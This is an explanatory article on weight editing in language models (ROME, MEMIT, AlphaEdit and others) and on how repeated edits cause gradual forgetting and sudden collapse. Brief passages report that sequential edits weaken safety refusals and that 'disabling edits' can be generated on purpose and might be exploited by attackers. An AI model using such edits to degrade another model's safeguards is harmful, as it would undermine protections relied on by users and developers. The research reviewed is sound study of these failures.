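# Damage to language models from repeated edits and safety patches

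## How a model's weights are edited and how the side effects are measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. Some of what it has learned is wrong, goes out of date or turns out to be unsafe. Retraining the whole model for each fault is too expensive, so developers patch it instead. Model editing, the most narrowly targeted kind of patch, is a small change to the weights meant to alter one fact or behaviour and leave the rest unchanged.

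A model that stays in use may need many patches. Experiments show that repeated edits can damage abilities they weren't meant to change. With some editing methods, the damage is gradual at first and then sudden. This raises the question of whether patches build up something like technical debt, in which quick software fixes make later changes harder. Most of the evidence comes from edits of facts in open models with 1.5 to 10 billion parameters (individual weights), so it applies only indirectly to safety patches in commercial models.

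### The feed-forward layer as a memory

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token. A stack of layers updates the hidden states in turn. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward part multiplies the hidden state by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix.

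Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that these feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, and proposed that they work as a memory. On this account, each row of the first matrix is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching row of the second matrix is a value that makes certain next words more likely. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key responded to passages about television shows, another to passages ending in a range of times. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the word a value favored most matched the actual next word of its key's most strongly activating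 passage only about 3.5% of the time, though this is far above chance.

Fact editors use a coarser version of this picture. Take the second matrix as a whole and call it W. Its input is the key vector k, the activity in the middle of the layer, and its output is the value vector v:

v = Wk

In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that many editing papers use, k has 6,400 entries and v has 1,600, so W contains about ten million numbers. All the facts that go through the layer share this matrix, and no row or column belongs to just one of them. The description of the layer as a memory is not yet established. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents it as "one interpretation".

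In this literature, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in the city of, Seattle). A model has the fact if it completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". To find where that happens, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual prompts. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model tended to lose the answer, then restored internal states from the clean run to see which ones recovered it. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered up to 8.7 of those points, and feed-forward parts mattered much more there than attention. Editors therefore rely on the working assumption that k stands for the subject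 and v carries what the model has stored about it. Locate-then-edit methods pick their layers this way and then compute the weight change by formula.

### The ROME update

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, comes from the same paper. It looks for a new matrix that sends k to a new value v_new and otherwise disturbs the layer's outputs as little as possible. This is a least-squares problem with one constraint, and it has an exact solution. The change to W is

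ΔW = (v_new − v_old) (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where

- k is the key vector for the subject of the edit;
- v_old = Wk is the value that the layer gives for that key now;
- v_new is the value that will make the model produce the new object;
- C is the average of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text, a record of which directions the keys usually point in, and C⁻¹ is its inverse;
- the raised T turns a column of numbers into a row.

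The numerator is a column vector times a row vector, which gives a matrix of the same shape as W. This matrix has rank one, meaning all its columns are multiples of a single vector. The denominator is the number kᵀC⁻¹k. Multiplying ΔW by k produces the same number in the numerator, so the two cancel and leave exactly v_new − v_old.

The editor computes k by running the model on several short texts that end in the subject's name, each with a different random opening, and averaging the key vectors at the name's last token. Meng and colleagues computed C once, from 100,000 keys collected from Wikipedia text, and reused it for every edit.

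The editor has to find v_new by gradient descent (many small steps, each of which lowers an error), because no formula gives it. It holds the weights fixed, puts a trial vector in place of the layer's output at the last token of the name, and adjusts that vector until the model gives the new object a high probability. The error includes a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the model should still call the Space Needle a tower after an edit that moves it to Paris. The search stops after at most 20 steps, and the editor then adds ΔW to the weights. The whole edit takes about two seconds on one graphics processor. The search doesn't take other subjects into account, so only C protects them.

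### MEMIT and batches of edits

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands at once and called the result MEMIT. For one layer, its update is

ΔW = RKᵀ (λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹

Here K holds the keys of all the new facts side by side, and R holds the difference between each fact's desired and current values. λ sets the weight of the old keys relative to the new ones and is typically 15,000. ROME requires the new fact to fit exactly, while MEMIT allows small errors on the new facts so that it disturbs the old ones less. Raising λ preserves more of the original behaviour, but fewer edits succeed.

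MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, on the idea that several small changes do less harm than one large one. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8. For each fact it first finds, again by gradient descent, a target for the hidden state at layer 8. It then changes layer 3 to supply a sixth of the gap between the current state and the target, reruns the model to see what remains, changes layer 4 to supply a fifth of that, and so on until layer 8 supplies whatever is left. With 10,000 false facts inserted in a single batch, the edits succeeded 98.9% of the time, but the share of correct results on neighbouring facts fell from 83.5% to 73.7%.

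Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, showed that ROME and MEMIT share the objective of keeping the outputs for old keys while fitting new ones, and differ only in whether the fit must be exact. Spreading an edit over several layers is a separate step that either method can use. Without that step, Gupta and colleagues made single edits to GPT-J with MEMIT and a more stable variant of ROME, and both got the same combined score, 92.34 out of 100. This gives some reason to expect that damage found with one method will also occur with the other, at least where the damage comes from the shared objective.

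### Why an edit leaks

Two dimensions are enough to show the side effect. Let C be the identity matrix, so that it drops out and the update becomes

ΔW = (v_new − v_old) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Suppose the edited key is (1, 0), and another fact, which nobody wants to change, has the key (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length 1. To move the edited key's value by (1, 0), the edit adds to W a matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this matrix by the edited key gives (1, 0), as intended. Multiplying it by the other key gives (0.6, 0), so the second fact's value also moves, by 0.6 of a unit, because the overlap between the two keys is 0.6. The value of a key at right angles to the edited one, such as (0, 1), would not move.

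A better C reduces the shift for keys that are common in the sample text, but partly by increasing it for rare ones. Suppose the direction (0.6, 0.8) is so common in ordinary text that C is nine times as large along it as along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). The same edit then shifts the untouched key's value by only about 0.1. But the value for a key at (0.8, −0.6) shifts by nearly 1.2, compared with 0.8 when C is the identity matrix.

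Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out the general case. If k_e is the edited key and k_j any other, the value of k_j shifts by

p × (v_new − v_old), where p = (k_eᵀC⁻¹k_j) / (k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e)

The leak p is zero only when the two keys are at right angles after whitening, a rescaling that evens out the heavily used and lightly used directions. The shifts add up over a series of edits. Hu and colleagues measured p in GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and three generations of Llama. In every layer they examined, p was near zero for most pairs of facts, but a minority overlapped much more. In larger models, the keys were closer to right angles.

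Their explanation is superposition, in which a network that has to represent more things than it has dimensions must let some of the directions overlap. They call this the fundamental reason that editing fails over a model's lifetime, but the algebra can't establish that. The formula gives only how far one layer's output moves, and the model's answer may not change as a result, since later layers may absorb a small shift and shifts from different edits can partly cancel.

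### Single, sequential and batch editing

In *Model Editing Can Hurt General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) distinguish the number of editing operations from the number of facts each operation changes. Single editing applies one operation to an unedited model. Sequential editing applies several operations in turn, each to the model produced by the previous one. Batch editing changes many facts in one operation, and can be single or sequential. "Ten thousand edits" may therefore mean one batch of 10,000 facts, a hundred batches of 100, or 10,000 operations that change one fact each, and results from one setting do not necessarily hold in another.

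The difference shows in the notation of Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*:

W_n = W_(n−1) + ΔW_n

In sequential editing, the old value for the nth edit is W_(n−1)k, which includes any changes earlier edits made to that key's value. The search for v_new also runs on the altered model, but C still comes from the original. In a single MEMIT batch, the editor computes the targets for all the facts from the same starting model.

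### Datasets and measures

Two datasets supply most of the edits in this literature. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, has 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes reworded prompts ("Gazi University is headquartered in") and prompts about other organisations based in Ankara, such as the broadcaster TRT Haber, whose locations the edit should not change. The statements are deliberately false so that the model gives them a low probability before the edit. Otherwise, an edit could count as successful just because the model already gave the new statement a high probability.

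ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is an older set of questions with true answers. A sample record contains the question "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", the answer to insert (1958), a rewording of the question, and an unrelated question about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike.

The standard measures go by the same names on both datasets but test different things.

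| Measure | On CounterFact | On ZsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success (efficacy) | The new object is more probable than the true one | The new answer is the model's top choice |
| Paraphrase score | The same test on reworded prompts | The same test on a reworded question |
| Locality (neighbourhood score, specificity) | For similar subjects, the true object is still more probable than the inserted one | The model's top choice on an unrelated question is correct |

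Each score is the percentage of cases that pass, and many papers also report the harmonic mean of the three.

The CounterFact tests compare two probabilities, so a model too broken to favour either answer scores about 50%. Liu and colleagues used MEMIT to edit the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with every fact in each dataset, one at a time. The final CounterFact scores were 51% for edit success and 49% for locality, which could be mistaken for partial success. On ZsRE, all three scores were below 1%.

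Locality on ZsRE hardly changed in Meng and colleagues' single-edit tests. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly before editing, and between 23% and 25% after an edit by any of the methods they tried. On CounterFact, by contrast, ordinary fine-tuning cut locality from 78.1% to 40.4%. Meng and colleagues concluded that the ZsRE score is "not a sensitive measure of model damage", because ZsRE picks its unrelated question at random, while damage is most likely among closely related subjects.

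Edit success scores can also be too high. Many tests use teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens of a multi-token answer before asking for the next one, so an early mistake can't affect later tokens. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that when the model wrote its own answer instead, success fell for every method, and fell most for the weak ones. Scores also depend on the form of the prompt. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) inserted ZsRE facts as questions and then asked for them as sentences to complete. In about 70% of cases, the model could not complete the sentence with the answer it had just given to the question.

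None of these measures covers general ability, meaning performance on tasks unrelated to the edits, so researchers also run ordinary benchmarks before and after editing. Gu and colleagues used eight kinds of task, including solving arithmetic word problems, summarising text and judging the sentiment of a sentence. Others use GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, or MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many school and professional subjects. A model has collapsed if its score falls to about the level of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU because each question has four options.

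Perplexity is an easier check to run and requires only ordinary text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token, so higher values mean worse predictions. If the model gave every actual next token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10; at one in a thousand, it would be 1,000.

### Other patches and three kinds of damage

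Developers also patch models without using a formula like ROME's. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of the wanted behaviour, and it can change every weight. Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the main versions. Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the unwanted text, which raises the model's error with no natural stopping point. A variant called NPO makes smaller changes to the weights as training proceeds. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model on the unwanted text, takes the difference in weights, and subtracts it from the original. Any of these can include a retain set, a sample of other text on which the model should perform as well as before. Learned add-ons leave the original weights alone and send some inputs through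 an extra module or memory, so the model needs additional components whenever it runs. Any of these methods, including editing, counts as a safety patch when the aim is to stop unsafe behaviour.

Damage from a series of patches is additive if each patch does as much damage as it would have done alone, and compounding if patches do more damage because others came before them. Suppose that each of ten patches lowers a benchmark score by half a point when applied to a fresh copy of a model. If applying all ten in a row lowers the score by five points, the damage is additive. If it lowers the score by eight, the damage is compounding. Telling the two apart requires also applying each patch on its own to the original model, because the later patches in a series may have been harder ones. Wuerkaixi and colleagues ran this comparison for unlearning, and their terms "accumulative decline" and "cascading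 degradation" roughly correspond to additive and compounding damage. Their second term is narrower, though, because it covers only cases where earlier unlearning has already partly erased the next target and a full-strength patch then overshoots.

Hidden damage is a loss, additive or compounding, that the tests normally run after a patch do not detect. The original ROME experiments include a small example. The automatic fluency measure, which checks for repetition, detected almost no problem in the edited model's writing. But fifteen volunteers who compared texts rated that model's writing somewhat less fluent than the writing of a model edited by constrained fine-tuning.

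## Gradual forgetting and sudden collapse as edits accumulate

Before 2024, most tests of model editing made one edit to a fresh copy of a model, or at most one large batch. The first studies of long sequences of edits found that the damage often comes in two phases. During gradual forgetting, the model loses earlier edits, neighbouring facts and some of its general ability. The model then collapses, sometimes within a single edit, and new edits also stop working.

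### The two phases in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

Gupta and colleagues described this pattern in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, using GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They drew four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact facts, with no subject edited twice, and inserted each sample one fact at a time. About every ten edits, they checked how many earlier edits were still in effect and tested the model on four GLUE tasks, which covered judging sentiment, spotting paraphrases, drawing inferences and recognising grammatical sentences.

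With ROME, almost every new edit succeeded until the model broke down, after about 100 edits in the worst case and about 1,000 in the best. The success rate of new edits therefore gave no warning, but the neighbourhood score and the GLUE scores gradually fell beforehand, and the number of forgotten edits gradually rose. Each edit concerned a different subject, so none should have overwritten another, and the forgetting suggests that edits affected unrelated facts. At the breakdown, the model abruptly forgot a huge number of its earlier edits and failed all four tasks, and new edits began to fail too.

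Gupta and colleagues also measured how far the edited layer had moved from its original weights. The distance grew slowly, then jumped when the model broke down. Their explanation is that training fits the layers of a transformer to one another, and repeated edits change only one layer until the others can no longer use its output. The timing is consistent with this explanation but doesn't show that slow drift caused the collapse. With ROME, a single edit produced the jump, and the same edit also disabled a previously unedited model. The breakdown point may therefore depend mostly on when such an edit comes up, which would help explain why it varied so much between samples.

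Gupta and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 2,000 facts into GPT-J, again one at a time. MEMIT's edits failed more often than ROME's, but GPT-J forgot only about a third as many and collapsed later, at about 1,400 edits. It kept its GLUE scores until then, whereas GPT-2 XL lost the ability to spot paraphrases long before it collapsed. The distance from the original weights again rose slowly and then spiked, but the fact that set off the collapse did no such harm when it was inserted first, which is evidence that the damage compounds.

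Not every method went through both phases. Fine-tuning the same layer, with a limit on how much the weights could change, erased earlier edits quickly but never led to a sudden collapse. MEND, which uses a separately trained network to compute the weight change, made the model forget its earlier edits almost at once.

### Eight tasks and the size of the weight change

Four GLUE tasks are a narrow test of general ability. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used eight kinds of task in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, the final version of the paper that distinguished single, sequential and batch editing. They applied four editors (ROME, MEMIT, MEND and KN) to GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, with facts from ZsRE. KN looks for individual neurons linked to a fact and changes them.

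When ROME and KN edited one fact at a time, scores swung widely but trended downward as edits accumulated. A single KN edit, which changed less than 1% of the parameters, reduced Llama 1's scores to nearly zero on all eight tasks. When MEND and MEMIT edited facts in a single batch, larger batches did more damage in most cases, so putting all the edits into one operation doesn't avoid the problem. Scores also trended downward over sequences of batches.

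Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to overfitting, meaning that the edits change the weights more than the new facts require. When they used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL, one edit changed 20% of the entries in the edited matrix by more than 7.7% of their original value, and 15 edits changed 73% of them by that much. The sum of all the absolute changes grew from about 9,100 after one edit to about 63,200 after 15. This sevenfold increase for fifteen times as many edits is consistent with the edits partly cancelling. The figures show no sign of compounding, but 15 edits are too few to say much about collapse.

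RECT, the remedy proposed by Gu and colleagues, keeps the 40% of entries in each update that change the most relative to the original weight and sets the rest to zero. It preserved over 94% of the editing performance and protected performance on most of the general tasks, but sentiment analysis remained a problem. Gu and colleagues left open whether RECT would work over longer sequences of edits.

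### How many edits a model tolerates

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for the number of edits at which a model's general abilities break down. They inserted facts from CounterFact one at a time and tested the models on MMLU, arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and a set of hard reasoning tasks. The table gives MMLU scores, in per cent, for three locate-then-edit methods on the 7-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

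| Edits | ROME, Llama 2 | ROME, Mistral | MEMIT, Llama 2 | MEMIT, Mistral | PMET, Llama 2 | PMET, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9 | 62.3 | 45.9 | 62.3 | 45.9 | 62.3 |
| 10 | 45.7 | 62.3 | 45.7 | 62.6 | 45.9 | 62.0 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 61.5 | 45.8 | 62.5 | 45.9 | 0 |
| 50 | 27.0 | 38.6 | 45.7 | 62.1 | 45.9 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 44.3 | 24.6 | 45.9 | 0 |
| 500 | not given | not given | 0 | 0 | 45.6 | 0 |

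The scores can fall below the 25% expected from guessing because the model had to write out its answer, and a collapsed model writes nothing usable. Li and colleagues call this the muting effect. In one of their examples, the unedited Llama 2 correctly answered 366 to a word problem about a program's downloads over three months. After 50 ROME edits, it wrote a readable but wrong solution that ended with the answer 9. After 100, it only repeated "4." After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models produced empty or random output.

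Li and colleagues conclude that most methods are safe for a few dozen edits at most. The table supports that for ROME, but it also shows that the damage depends heavily on the combination of method and model. PMET did almost no harm to Llama 2 in 500 edits but destroyed Mistral in 20. MEND left Llama 2's MMLU score unchanged after 1,000 edits, which seems inconsistent with its poor results in Gupta and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues did not check whether the edits lasted, so some methods may have done little damage because they barely changed the model.

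Their figures suggest that editing harms some abilities much more than others near the breaking point, although they report that it harms all abilities about equally. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama 2 had lost less than two points on MMLU but almost a third of its GSM8K score, falling from 14.4% to 9.9%. After ten PMET edits, Mistral's MMLU score was nearly intact, but its CommonsenseQA score had dropped from 69.5% to 37.9%. A developer who ran only MMLU after each edit would have missed both drops.

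### Model size and instruction tuning

Li and colleagues tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and concluded that larger models suffer fewer side effects, as might be expected because their keys overlap less. But the study's figures don't show a steady trend. After ten ROME edits, the two smallest models scored zero on MMLU. The next two, with roughly 1 and 2.8 billion parameters, still scored 25.5% and 22.7%, but the two largest, with 6.9 and 12 billion, scored only 1.9% and 2.6%. After 100 edits, all six scored zero.

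The Pythia models are also a poor choice for this test. Before any editing, they scored between 24% and 28% on MMLU, about what guessing gives, so their scores show only whether a model can still produce an answer. With MEMIT, none of the six models' scores changed much over 100 edits. The post-edit results for the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models are identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.

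The evidence on instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into one that follows requests, is also mixed. Li and colleagues found that tuned models decline more slowly than base models. Results for Mistral edited with ROME fit this finding. After 100 edits, the base model scored zero on MMLU and the tuned model scored 18.8%. With MEMIT, however, the base model did better, scoring 24.6% while the tuned model scored zero.

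Over 100 MEMIT edits, the tuned Llama 2 model lost about a tenth of its GSM8K score, while the base model lost almost a third. The ROME results are harder to trust because the base model may have been tested twice. The tuned model's reported scores are almost the same as the base model's at every step, and a single edit appears to cut its GSM8K score from 20.3% to 15.3%, exactly the base model's figure.

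### Safety scores after editing

Li and colleagues' most quoted finding is probably that even dozens of edits can compromise a model's safety. They measured safety with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which tests whether the model can classify statements as hateful or not. Neither benchmark measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is the purpose of most safety patches.

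TruthfulQA scores fell only slightly at first. After 20 ROME edits, the tuned Llama 2 had dropped from 30.2% to 29.1%, and the tuned Mistral from 39.2% to 38.7%. After 50 edits, they had fallen to 25.0% and 26.4%, but their MMLU scores had also fallen, so this looks more like general damage than a separate loss of safety.

The ToxiGen scores are even less informative. The unedited models scored between 42% and 52% on a choice between two labels, which is no better than chance. Some scores rose after heavy editing. Base Mistral went from 42.5% to 56.7% after 100 ROME edits, when its MMLU score was zero. Li and colleagues suspected that such gains came from disrupting the model, and the scores support this. Several of the most heavily edited models scored either 43.3% or 56.7%, which add up to 100%. A model that gives every statement the same label would get one of these two scores, depending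 on the label.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026) tested safety behaviour more directly in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. AlphaEdit is a locate-then-edit method that confines each weight change to directions that a sample of existing keys does not use. They ran edited models on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and still answers harmless ones that look similar. Long sequences of edits worsened refusal behaviour in initially capable models, but they also lowered scores on tests of reading and common sense, so here too the loss may be part of a wider decline. Still, this result is a better reason for concern than the 2024 figures, because developers deliberately train models to refuse unsafe requests.

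### Newer and larger models

Later models of 7 to 8 billion parameters have not proved much more resistant to damage from the older editing methods. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several of these models, with further checks on models of 13 and 14 billion parameters, and found that most methods that change weights collapse under sequential editing. In a version of Llama trained to reason step by step before it answers, ten ROME edits lowered average accuracy on reasoning tasks by less than three points, but 100 edits brought it close to zero. RECT did no better over 100 edits, which partly answers the question Gu and colleagues left open. AlphaEdit did almost no harm to reasoning over the same 100 edits.

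The amount of damage still depends heavily on the model. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a study of medical facts, 100 MEMIT edits took an 8-billion-parameter Llama from 79.2% to about 26% on HellaSwag, a four-option test of common sense. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model started at 80.4% and never fell below 77.6%. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports a similar difference between models after 1,000 edits. MEMIT left Qwen at 60.5% on MMLU and Mistral at 24.3%, though its record of ordinary keys was built from fewer text samples than the published setting calls for. AlphaEdit, often the safer method, brought Qwen down to 27.5%. The paper aptly calls the pattern "idiosyncratic rather than principled".

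Newer methods mostly increase the number of edits a model can take before it breaks down. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit was stable up to 3,000 edits, as its developers had reported, but degraded after about 5,000. Even within the stable range, after 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, locality on CounterFact had dropped from 89.5% to 69.0%, although 99% of the edits succeeded.

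Both phases also appear in *HoReN* (2026), which tested long sequences of edits on Llama 3.1. AlphaEdit's locality score dropped suddenly, from 0.65 at 2,000 edits to 0.03 at 5,000. With UltraEdit, a newer method, the score fell gradually, from 0.53 at 2,000 edits to 0.42 at 10,000. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) tested 15,000 edits on Llama 3 but stopped at 5,000 on Qwen2.5, because further edits caused severe collapse with every method it used. A few methods seem to avoid this pattern. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports largely steady GLUE scores for three of them over 30,000 edits to Llama 3.

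These counts apply to short facts. Models appear to tolerate fewer edits when the inserted material is longer. In *ManiEdit*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted whole passages of text, and the existing methods they tried collapsed within a few hundred edits. Their own method kept general ability within 1 to 2% of the original on most tasks after 500 edits.

Gradual forgetting is easiest to see in an experiment by Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on 1,000 facts, training on each one until the model had learned it before moving to the next. Afterward, the model retained 96% of the last 200 facts but only 51% of the first 200. When they made several passes through the whole set instead, it retained at least 97% of every group of 200.

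By combining that approach with small batches and a careful choice of layer, Yang and colleagues made 100,000 edits to a model without reducing its general ability. In separate tests, they edited models with up to 72 billion parameters. This is strong evidence that a model can take in many new facts without being ruined, but weaker evidence about edits made one after another, because they handle each new edit by adding it to all the old ones and fine-tuning on the whole collection again.

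There is otherwise little evidence from larger models. *HoReN* includes models of 20 and 32 billion parameters, but the methods tested on them store edits in added components, so those results don't show how well the original weights would tolerate repeated changes. None of these studies edited a frontier commercial model, which outside researchers can't do without access to the weights. We don't know whether such a model would tolerate dozens of edits or many thousands.

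## Collapse caused by a single edit

When a model collapses at its 400th edit, the cause may be accumulated damage from the first 399 edits or the 400th edit alone. A researcher can check by applying the 400th edit to an unedited copy of the model. When Gupta and colleagues ran this test in their study of the two phases, ROME's suspect edits still destroyed the model, while MEMIT's did not.

Gupta and colleagues called ROME's destructive edits "disabling edits." Applied to a fresh model, a disabling edit still inserted the new fact, but it moved the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far from their original values as a normal edit did. They described these edits as "a fundamental limitation of ROME" and warned that attackers might exploit them. Within months, two research groups had traced the disabling edits to an inconsistency in ROME's code.

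### How often one edit is enough

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, searched systematically for single edits that cause collapse. They used ROME to insert CounterFact facts, each into a fresh copy of the model, and looked for jumps in perplexity because locality scores can miss a collapse. Of the 21,919 facts, 77 collapsed GPT-2 XL, 85 collapsed GPT-J and 21 collapsed the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The worst edit to GPT-J raised the model's perplexity from 50 to about 184,000 and lowered its score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 61% to zero.

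At these rates, chance differences in when the first disabling edit occurs could produce most of the variation in ROME's breaking point, which ranged from about 100 edits to about 1,000. If 77 of the 21,919 facts each disable GPT-2 XL when edited, a random series of edits will reach one of them after about 285 edits on average. About 30% of such series will reach one within the first 100 edits, and about 3% will get through 1,000 edits without one.

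### Hard and ordinary facts in sequence

Yang and colleagues then edited models with two sets of facts, one fact at a time as before, but without resetting the model between edits. One set had 107 hard facts, drawn from those that had caused a collapse, and the other had 107 ordinary facts from the rest of CounterFact. They tested four methods on the same three models.

On the hard facts, nearly every combination of method and model collapsed in fewer than 60 edits. MEMIT did not collapse GPT-2 XL, but only 23 of its 107 edits succeeded. Fine-tuning nearly collapsed GPT-J, raising its perplexity more than fivefold. The table gives the results for Llama 2, with benchmark scores in per cent. PIQA is a two-option test of physical common sense, the MMLU column covers four of that benchmark's 57 subjects, and Natural Questions asks for short factual answers.

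| Method and facts | Perplexity | PIQA | HellaSwag | MMLU | LAMBADA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37 | 78.5 | 57.1 | 36.9 | 68.1 | 18.6 |
| ROME, ordinary | 38 | 78.0 | 56.6 | 36.8 | 67.3 | 17.3 |
| ROME, hard | 119 billion | 54.0 | 26.1 | 25.4 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMIT, ordinary | 100 | 70.7 | 47.5 | 28.3 | 49.2 | 1.2 |
| MEMIT, hard | 68,500 | 52.6 | 25.5 | 24.7 | 0 | 0.1 |
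| Fine-tuning, ordinary | 2,170 | 57.6 | 29.9 | 27.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, hard | 2,120 | 58.9 | 30.4 | 23.9 | 0 | 0 |
| MEND, ordinary | 44,600 | 51.6 | 25.5 | 25.6 | 0 | 0 |
| MEND, hard | 40,700 | 52.9 | 26.3 | 23.0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether ROME ruined the model depended on which set of facts it edited, while fine-tuning and MEND ruined the model with either set. With MEMIT, editing ordinary facts nearly tripled perplexity and cut the score on Natural Questions from 18.6% to 1.2%, so Yang and colleagues are too generous in saying that it preserved the model's abilities on those facts.

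The ROME result is also hard to reconcile with the tests by Li and colleagues, in which Llama 2 collapsed within 100 ROME edits. Yang and colleagues excluded the hard facts from their ordinary set, but this is unlikely to explain the difference, because only 21 facts in CounterFact disable Llama 2 and a random sample of 100 would include one only about 9% of the time. The two set-ups probably differed in some other way.

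### Two keys in one equation

*The Fall of ROME* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) and *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) independently identified the cause. In GPT-2 XL, Yang and colleagues found that kᵀC⁻¹k, the denominator in ROME's formula, averaged 9.6 for ordinary edits and 0.04 for the edits that caused collapse, while the numerator only doubled in size. The huge updates therefore came from dividing by a number close to zero. The denominator shrank by a similar factor in GPT-J and Llama 2.

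In the published formula, k is the same vector everywhere, an average over several texts that put different words in front of the subject's name. The code used two vectors. Call the average k_avg, and call the key for the subject's name with nothing in front of it k_bare. The code computed

ΔW = (v_new − Wk_bare) (C⁻¹k_avg)ᵀ / (k_avgᵀC⁻¹k_bare)

The denominator for a single key is the squared length of that key after whitening, so it is always positive and can be tiny only if the key is tiny. With two keys, it measures their overlap, which can be close to zero even when both keys are long.

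The two-dimensional example from the first section shows the effect. Let C be the identity matrix, let k_avg be (1, 0), and suppose the edit has to move the subject's value by (1, 0). If k_bare is (0.9, 0.4), the denominator is 0.9, and the edit adds about 1.1 to the top left corner of W, close to the 1 that the published formula would add. If k_bare is (0.01, 1), the denominator is 0.01, and the edit adds 100. Multiplying this change by k_bare still gives exactly (1, 0), so an edit that disables the model still counts as a success. But the value for the unrelated key (0.6, 0.8) moves by 60, instead of the 0.6 it would move under the published formula.

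For most subjects, the two keys are similar and the inconsistency does little harm. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, almost all the exceptions were single-token subjects at the start of the prompt. Each token in these models can take in information only from itself and the tokens before it. The first token has nothing before it, and its key is very unlike the keys of later tokens. Yang and colleagues found the same difference in the first tokens of ordinary prompts, so it existed before any editing. It disappeared when they put random text in front of the hard subjects.

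Llama 2 mostly avoids collapse because its tokenizer puts a special marker at the start of every text, so the subject never comes first. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, editing the facts that had broken GPT-2 XL and GPT-J also broke Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3. Llama 2's own 21 collapse cases follow a different pattern. Most involve names of people or organisations in a particular format, and Yang and colleagues could not explain why the keys in these cases diverge.

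The pattern is regular enough that researchers can produce disabling edits on purpose. For *The Butterfly Effect*, Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write false statements about common one-word subjects. When ROME inserted 1,392 of these statements into GPT-2 XL, each on its own, 469 raised the model's perplexity above 1,000. That is about one in three, compared with one in 285 for CounterFact.

### What consistent keys changed

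Both groups repaired ROME by using k_avg throughout. Yang and colleagues call their version C-ROME, and Gupta and colleagues call theirs r-ROME. For the edits that had collapsed GPT-2 XL, the highest perplexity afterward fell from about 26,000 to 71, compared with 69 for the unedited model. The perplexities of GPT-J and Llama 2 also stayed close to their original values.

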